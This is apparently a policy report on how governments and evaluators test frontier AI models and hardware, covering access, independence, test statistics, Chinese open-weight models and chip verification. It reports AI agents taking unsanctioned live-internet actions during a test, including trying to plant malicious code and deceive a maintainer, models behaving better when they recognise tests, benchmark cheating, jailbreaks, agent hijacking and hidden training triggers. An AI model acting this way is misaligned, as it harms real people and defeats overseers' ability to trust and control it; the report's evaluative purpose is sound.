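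Choosing what to test includes choosing the model's version and settings as well as the questions. A tester who can access only the finished product, with its filters on, learns whether the filters work at the time of the test, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

Testers without enough expertise cannot tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was broken. When many clients use the same evaluator, its mistakes can affect all of them. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had reached real systems during cyber tests that were supposed to be isolated. Irregular, a private security firm, traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one faulty test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

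Computing power matters because a model often does better on a task when it can use more of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare results over time. It allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks, and judges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that performance would probably still improve beyond that. A tester with a small budget may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model. When a model is available only through its owner's service, most of the computing happens on the supplier's machines, so the tester has to pay for requests as well as have its own equipment. Free credits from the supplier would cover the requests, but the tester would then depend on the supplier for funding.

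An evaluator whose income depends on the supplier has a reason to soften its wording or avoid awkward questions. Readers should therefore discount its favourable findings, but they can largely trust its unfavourable ones.

The earlier hospital example helps illustrate the effect of a veto over publication. The chance of a serious flaw was 5 percent. If an evaluator runs the same test and publishes a failure, that chance rises to about 30 percent. Deployment was worthwhile only if the chance was below about 9 percent, so the government should reject the model.

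Now suppose that evaluators test only half of all models and that suppliers block publication of every failure. The government can't distinguish a model that failed from one that nobody tested. Without a published result, the chance of a flaw rises to only about 8 percent, so the government deploys a model that it would have rejected if it had seen the result. A published pass is as informative as before, so a supplier with a veto can truthfully say that every published finding is accurate.

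### Four kinds of checker

| Condition | Developer's own safety report | Private evaluator admitted by the developer | Government institute with voluntary access | Regulator with statutory powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Complete access, but for the party making the claim | Only what the contract grants | No | Yes |
| Choice of what to test | Developer chooses | Partly, by negotiation | Yes, within the access it gets | Yes, within its legal remit |
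| Expertise | Yes | Usually | Depends on hiring; strong in Britain | Depends on hiring |
| Computing power | Yes | Often partly from the developer | Yes, if the budget allows | Yes, if the budget allows |
| Funding outside the supplier's control | No | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to publish or act | Developer decides | Often subject to approval or redaction | Can publish, cannot compel | Can compel; may have to keep secrets |

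A developer's own report can still be useful, especially when it contains something the developer would rather not admit. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI told customers that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Reassurances deserve less weight. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to say more about the limits of its behavioural tests, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A ministry that made its decision on launch day would not have had this fuller explanation.

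A company that must give a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, access can still be slow and hand over the minimum. Voluntary testers sometimes get more. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But a regulator can return after the product is in use. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that evaluation should continue over time and have a legal basis, and that existing rules on procurement and performance measurement already provide much of the authority for this.

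### What the British agreements leave to the developer

Britain's AISI probably comes closer to independence than any other government tester in a middle power. It has public money and its own researchers, and it designs its own tests. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an interview reported in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the big Western companies.

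The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models for 36 months, but the agreement is voluntary and not legally binding. It does not define "priority technical access", name a model or set a deadline for access before release. It also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service and a version of Gemini for English schools, so Britain clearly wants more from the company than models to test, although the memorandum rules out any advantage for Google in public procurement.

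AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". The developers therefore decide whether AISI gets a model, which version it gets, how long before release it gets access, and whether it can switch off the filters ordinary customers face.

In September 2026, evidence emerged that the US government may also influence access to models. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes an AISI letter that supports the press report about Mythos 5.1. According to the letter, Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. ANI also cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them.

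On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* presents this as the end of an American block, but the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

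Britain could make the arrangement a legal duty. Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans he announced in October include no new regulatory powers and no obligations on developers. A statute would help with a reluctant company, but it would not settle what happens when American law forbids the company to comply.

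### What AISI found in 2026

In April AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, on a simulated 32-step attack against a small corporate network. The model started with a foothold inside the network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* stresses that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, a limit AISI had itself pointed out.

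AISI then received a later version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the later version's favour nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally capable. But the improvement is probably real, because the later version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

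The two results show how much it matters which version is tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the weaker version was an early internal one and that Anthropic gave its partners the stronger one. AISI's April figure therefore seems to have understated the capability of the model the partners were using. AISI could correct the figure because it still had access to the model, which an evaluator whose contract had ended in April would have lacked.

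AISI's other major finding of the year came from a test that went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July, it carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

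Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, but these rates are poor estimates of how often the models misbehave. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left online. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, so the agent believed there was no permitted way to finish the task. Nobody can buy either model in the configuration AISI used, and AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

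The episode reflects both well and badly on AISI as an independent checker. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July. It then published a full account, which embarrassed AISI and two companies whose goodwill it needs. It also said it planned to have METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, review the incident. In late September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Relying on voluntary access does not seem to have softened AISI's published findings, but outsiders cannot know whether it affected what AISI chose to test or leave unpublished.

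### Why access alone is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions in its title against treating access as proof. An evaluator working in the developer's office can still run a bad experiment. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what exactly somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. AISI's April result supports the claim that Mythos Preview can sometimes take over a small, undefended network once inside, but not the claim that it can break into a bank.

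In July 2025, AISI made a similar complaint about other researchers' tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users' intentions. It found that many relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts, and more access would not have fixed these flaws.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in testing and act differently in use. It recommends deeper access, including to the model's inner workings. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound, because someone who sees only a model's answers is unlikely to be able to tell whether it is behaving well only for the test. The sceptics are right that access is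 not enough, but a state needs it to run any experiments on a closed model, and it learns to design better experiments by running them.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

Private evaluators have the hardest time with funding and publication. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed other ties to them, according to NPR. It says its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with those companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

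These pressures can affect what a report says. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they had feared deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgment.

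Gabriel Alfour takes the criticism further in an essay summarised in Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities*. He argues that evaluators depend on companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms, and that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if somebody has to act on it. A reply to the essay, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, partly defends the evaluators. It argues that experts are rare, so people will move between companies and evaluators as they do between banks and financial regulators, and that criticising particular decisions is fairer than criticising friendships. It accepts that evaluators' fear of losing access if they speak out is a serious problem.

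A government testing institute avoids most of the financial pressure. It can also answer Alfour's point about action, because the state it belongs to can refuse to buy the model. Like METR, it fears losing access, and so far it is no better protected against that.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would offer similar access. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled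 or government sources.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make such evaluators "meaningfully independent." The researchers wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture does not meet that condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

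The right to publish took longer to settle. Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control," but Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. On 15 October it announced much better terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their publications, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, still need Anthropic's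 approval to publish.

Redactions can remove the part of a report that a government most needs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, and METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

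None of the announced terms gives a foreign government any right to the findings. A ministry in Seoul or Ottawa can read what METR publishes, on the same day as the public and with the same omissions. The White House accord that six companies signed in late September includes a commitment to outside evaluation, but it is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners report to a public authority with power over the bank, while METR reports to its own management and the public. No government is entitled to see what METR had to leave out of its published findings.

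### Testing, receiving results and reading a summary

Governments that do not test frontier models themselves can try to get results from one that does. Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, said interest in AISI's work grew after its April test of Mythos Preview, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on AI safety. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists aims that include sharing information and expertise on AI capabilities and risks, and on the best ways to test. "Sharing information" could mean anything from a phone call to handing over the complete records of every test run. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States had broader terms, which also covered joint tests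 and shared access to models, according to AISI.

A state that reads only the published summary learns what the tester chooses to release, and only when the tester releases it. In April, such a state knew that Mythos Preview had completed the simulated attack 3 times in 10. It had to wait for AISI's next publication to learn that a later version had completed it 6 times in 10.

A state that receives the full results, including the failed runs, the settings and the transcripts, can judge the work for itself. With the records of the July runs, its specialists could separate the runs that AISI had set up incorrectly from the rest and form their own view of how worried to be. They still could not test for anything that AISI had not tested for. The records might also be incomplete if the developer had given AISI information in confidence and would not let it be shared abroad.

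A state that does its own testing can try the model in its own language and on copies of its own government systems, and repeat the test when the supplier issues a new version. Australia could make competent use of British test results by hiring a few people who know how to read them. But to test an unreleased American model itself, it would need the developer's consent and, after September, perhaps Washington's as well.

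## Checking a foreign AI model

A government can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's consent. Testers in the United States, Britain and Japan have all published results for such models. These tests are the best guide to how a check works in practice and what a foreign buyer can and can't learn from it.

### A check from start to finish

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's testing body, finished checking it about three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives enough detail to follow the check from the claim to the result.

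The check starts with a claim precise enough to test. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers), and that its ability was roughly between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when all three processed similar amounts of text. A ministry should also decide at this stage what result would change its plans. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, gives the same advice to testers short of time and staff, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

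Next, the tester has to choose which version of the model to test. GLM-5.2 comes in a full version and a compressed one that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. CAISI used the compressed version because Z.ai seemed to be serving it to its own customers.

CAISI downloaded the model's parameters from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or adjust the answers. But CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which it warned might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

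Anyone can repeat a public benchmark, but the answers may have been in the model's training data. CAISI used several public benchmarks as well as PortBench, its own unpublished test. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language and is scored on the share of hidden test cases that the new program passes.

The tester then has to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended. Without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to show that its own set-up worked. Any tester about to contradict a developer should do the same, because the developer's first reply will be that the tester ran the model badly. Even with a careful set-up, models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

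Testers need to read at least a sample of the transcripts as well as count correct answers. A model that recalls a published solution answers correctly but shows little about how it would handle a new problem. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes the security firm Irregular's tests of GLM-5.2's successor.

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, plus or minus 4.5, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, plus or minus 4.0. If those margins are standard errors, the 19-point gap is about three times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, as Z.ai had claimed, but that it was significantly weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6. The comparison with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 therefore looks too generous to GLM-5.2.

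Such margins of error account for chance but not for the tester's choices. On ExploitBench, a public test of a model's ability to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in this assessment and 24 percent in a joint British and American one later in July.

The last step is to retest. By 17 September, CAISI had already published an assessment of GLM-5.3. A ministry that runs a downloaded copy can test the new version before it switches, but one that uses the supplier's service has to retest whenever the supplier announces a change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes.

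### What each level of access reveals

A tester who can only query a model learns what an ordinary user would get, but often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

Early tests may also have to be narrow. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had released the model's parameters. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which gave a wider margin of error than for the other models.

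Some testers get access to models with safeguards removed. These safeguards include filters that the supplier runs around the model and refusals that the model learned in training. When CAISI measured the capabilities of American models for comparison with GLM-5.2, it had versions with the filters off but left the learned refusals in place. Only the developer of a closed model can provide a version without the filters.

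A tester who has the parameters can also remove the learned refusals. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with another congressional committee, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars in computing. The tester can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which reveals small changes that would not show in the answers alone. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so its results show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. Misuse could be easier once the refusals are removed.

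Most middle powers can therefore examine a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed model from an American ally, but the Chinese model is not necessarily safer.

### What a test with no failures proves

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 requests and a failure rate of 1 percent, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent, so 300 refusals in a row give an upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence.

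The same reasoning works for any number of trials. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. A single failure would raise it to about 1.6 percent.

A 1 percent bound on the failure rate may not be very reassuring, because it allows up to 500 failures a day if a ministry sends the model 50,000 requests a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

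The trials also have to be independent. Asking 30 questions in ten wordings each makes 300 requests, but if the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, they count as only 30 trials and the bound is about 10 percent. CAISI's set of openly malicious cyber requests has 30 items, so even a perfect score would leave the same bound.

Kimi K3 shows how narrow such a result can be. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never reached the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target. The rule gives an upper bound of about 7 percent on its success rate for tasks of that kind. But UK AISI and CAISI also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at taking over a simulated company network, and it succeeded once. Someone who saw only the ExploitBench result might have concluded that the model could not carry out a serious attack.

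The bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled, including the model version, language, settings and amount of computing. For example, testers can learn very little about how a model responds to hostile requests in Thai from three hundred polite requests in English.

### Whether the supplier serves the model the government tested

To check whether the copy of a downloaded model in use is the same as the one tested, a tester can compute a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint of the files that changes if even one parameter changes. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, which answers the question almost completely.

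But a fingerprint identifies only exact copies, since a retrained model has a new fingerprint. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A ministry could buy software from a local firm without knowing that it contained a foreign model, so it would have to ask for the model's origin in the contract.

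For a model available only as a service, the best method is still to repeat a fixed set of questions. The number needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose the tested model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and a cheaper substitute answers 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the switch, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the ministry needs about 290 questions each time. If the supplier sends only a tenth of requests to the substitute, the average score falls by one point, and the ministry needs more than 25,000. Comparing the wording of answers as well as their correctness would catch many changes sooner.

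This method cannot rule out that the supplier recognises the test account and gives it a better model. The ministry can make that harder by mixing test questions into its staff's normal traffic and replacing them often. The method also cannot detect changes to the model that don't affect its answers to the test questions.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using secure hardware to confirm that the model in service has the same parameters as the one tested. It cautions that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The supplier would also have to cooperate.

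### Differences by language, nationality and political subject

CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. CAISI asked the model political questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A Singaporean agency that tested the model only in English would have missed most of the agreement with party talking points that Mandarin-speaking users would see.

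Other models may not follow this pattern. When CAISI earlier tested DeepSeek models with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, the party's narratives appeared consistently in both English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. A buyer therefore has to test each model in every language its people will use.

The best method is to send pairs of requests that differ in one detail. The ministry might ask for the same legal advice twice, once as a user who says she is Korean and once as one who says she is American. Graders who don't know which answer is which then score both. For political subjects, the ministry needs questions written by people who know the country's own disputes. *Hawkish AI?*, a study of DeepSeek's foreign-policy biases by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly recommends that national security organisations keep testing models against realistic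 scenarios.

The number of combinations limits what testing can rule out. Five languages, ten nationalities and twenty subjects make 1,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1 percent in each would take 300,000 requests without a failure. Software can send that many, but people who speak the languages have to check at least some of the grading. Several governments can share the work by running joint multilingual tests.

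Paired tests also don't show why a difference exists. Poor answers in Korean may come from a shortage of Korean training data rather than from anyone's intention. Users get poor answers either way, but a developer is more likely to fix a data shortage than an intentional difference once someone reports it.

### Behaviour planted in training

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data so that it learns something its users would not want. The most worrying kind creates a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might normally write sound programs but leave a security hole when a file names one ministry's payment system. The developer, an employee, or an outsider whose web pages ended up in the training data could plant such a behaviour.

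Normal testing is unlikely to find the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. The 3/*n* rule does not help either, because it applies only to requests like those in the test.

The best available approach is to combine several methods, though none of them can show that a model is free of hidden behaviour. Testers can guess likely triggers, such as the names of their own agencies, politicians and software. If they have the model's parameters, they can also use automated search to look for inputs that cause strange behaviour, examine what happens inside the model, and retrain it on clean data to try to weaken anything hidden.

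The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee is right about the limits of evaluation, but the same limits apply to American models, and failing to rule out sabotage is not evidence that it occurred.

A clean test should therefore reassure a ministry less on this question than on the other three. The ministry can do more by limiting the damage a hidden behaviour could cause. It can run the model without an internet connection, give it access to as few systems as possible, and have separate tools and people check any code the model writes.

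### Whether the safeguards hold

Safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing a model, and they should also stop outsiders from hijacking it. Protection against hijacking matters more to a ministry that wants an agent to read its email, because an attacker can hide instructions in a message and the agent may follow them.

CAISI's first test of DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three of its models with four American ones and found two serious weaknesses. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on the American models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings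 and Risks*.

GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's July test. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to work as an agent and build an attack step by step. The safeguards seemed to respond more to openly hostile wording than to the task itself.

The results for GLM-5.3 are worse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so a buyer would be wise to repeat the test.

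For open-weight models, though, refusal rates are a poor measure of the danger from criminals, who can remove the safeguards. Criminals could also use a Chinese model to attack a bank that had never bought one. The congressional investigators cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

The best way to test a model's resistance to hijacking is to let skilled attackers, human or automated, adapt their attacks to it and measure how long it resists. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. The model seemed to resist automated attacks that adapted to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones. Attacks invented after these tests could still hijack it.

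CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters. A ministry would probably add its own, so it should test the complete system its staff will use. UK AISI notes that Singapore's AI Safety Institute has published advice on how to do this.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most published government tests of Chinese models ask how capable they are, and compare them with American models.

| Published | Tester | Model | Design | Main finding on capability |
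|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | US | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | US | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 capability benchmarks and political questions | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks in 5 fields | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | US | GLM-5.2 | 9 capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
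| July 2026 | US and UK | Kimi K3 | 41 exploit tasks and one simulated network | Reached step 17 of 32 on average; best American models reached 28.5 |
| July 2026 | UK | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months behind on cyber |

The DeepSeek V4 Pro test is the best evidence that a developer's own figures should be checked. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind the best American models. When CAISI (2026) ran its own set, including two non-public benchmarks, the gap was about eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing the results, but it could still have chosen a set that happened to suit American models.

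CAISI compares models using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

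A single score can hide differences that matter to a buyer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent on a test of scientific reasoning and Opus 4.6 scored 72, but on abstract puzzles DeepSeek scored 46 and Opus 63. CAISI gives five fields equal weight, but a health ministry would probably weight them differently.

The British comparison covers only cyber ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need ten years of experience. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On a simulated company network, with ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older.

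UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to be narrowing, though two models are weak evidence of a trend. UK AISI also thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to optimise their performance. In September, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could.

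Computing for such tests is cheap. UK AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Ten runs of each would cost less than $500, so a country that wants to repeat the work mainly needs specialists and a simulated network.

### Whether a rival government's test is independent

CAISI is about as independent of Chinese developers as a tester can be. It runs their models on its own servers with public money, and the developers cannot stop it from publishing. But it is not independent of American companies' interests, which is a problem for third countries. Part of its role is to help secure American leadership in AI. When it published its first DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that they proved "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous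 and shortsighted." For Brazil or Indonesia, American AI is also foreign. Congress has a similar interest, and the House investigators' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative."

This interest seems to affect the choice of questions and the presentation more than the measurements. CAISI's political test counts only the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so a Brazilian ministry can't use it to learn how American models treat disputes with Washington.

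CAISI has also published results that were awkward for American companies. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The British and American institutes also agree fairly closely on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, although they work together too often for this to count as full confirmation.

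A third country can therefore give more weight to CAISI's praise of Chinese models than to its criticism, and repeat any unfavourable test that matters to its decision. It can cheaply download the same DeepSeek model and try common jailbreaks on it. But outsiders can't rerun PortBench or CAISI's private hijacking test without the tasks. Canada's AI Safety Institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods, and withhold only sensitive details such as dangerous test data. If CAISI followed this advice more fully, its results would be more useful to other countries.

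On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3, which found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Six weeks earlier, CAISI had described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so the Japanese result was probably not a surprise. But because the model's parameters were public, Japan could test it without permission from Beijing or Washington, and it can run the same test on the next version.

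## Checking chips and data centres

A government has to check hardware to find out whether the chips it has bought contain a hidden off-switch, what a foreign company is running in a domestic data centre, or whether another country is preparing a much larger training run. Testing a model does not answer these questions. The government's physical access to the hardware differs in each case.

A buyer of chips can unplug them, take them apart and destroy a few, but it lacks the design files and the keys the manufacturer uses to sign software updates. A host state has legal authority over the building, the power supply and the cables, but the machines and the data on them belong to someone else. A state worried about AI development abroad has no physical access unless the other country lets its inspectors in.

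### How location verification works

The US government restricts which countries can receive the best AI chips, but smugglers have got many chips past the restrictions. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Location verification would let an exporter check that a chip sold to a firm in Singapore is still there.

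The cheapest way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km and cannot be in mainland China. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds allows for a distance of 6,000 km, which includes most of China, but a slow network could also cause the delay, so a late reply doesn't show that the chip has moved.

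Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware and classes this method as near-term. Several dozen servers would be enough, and Ansari cites an estimate that they would cost less than a million dollars over several years. As Scher and Thiergart point out, the result is only as trustworthy as the protection of the chip's private key. It also does not show what the chip is computing.

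### Why buyers distrust it

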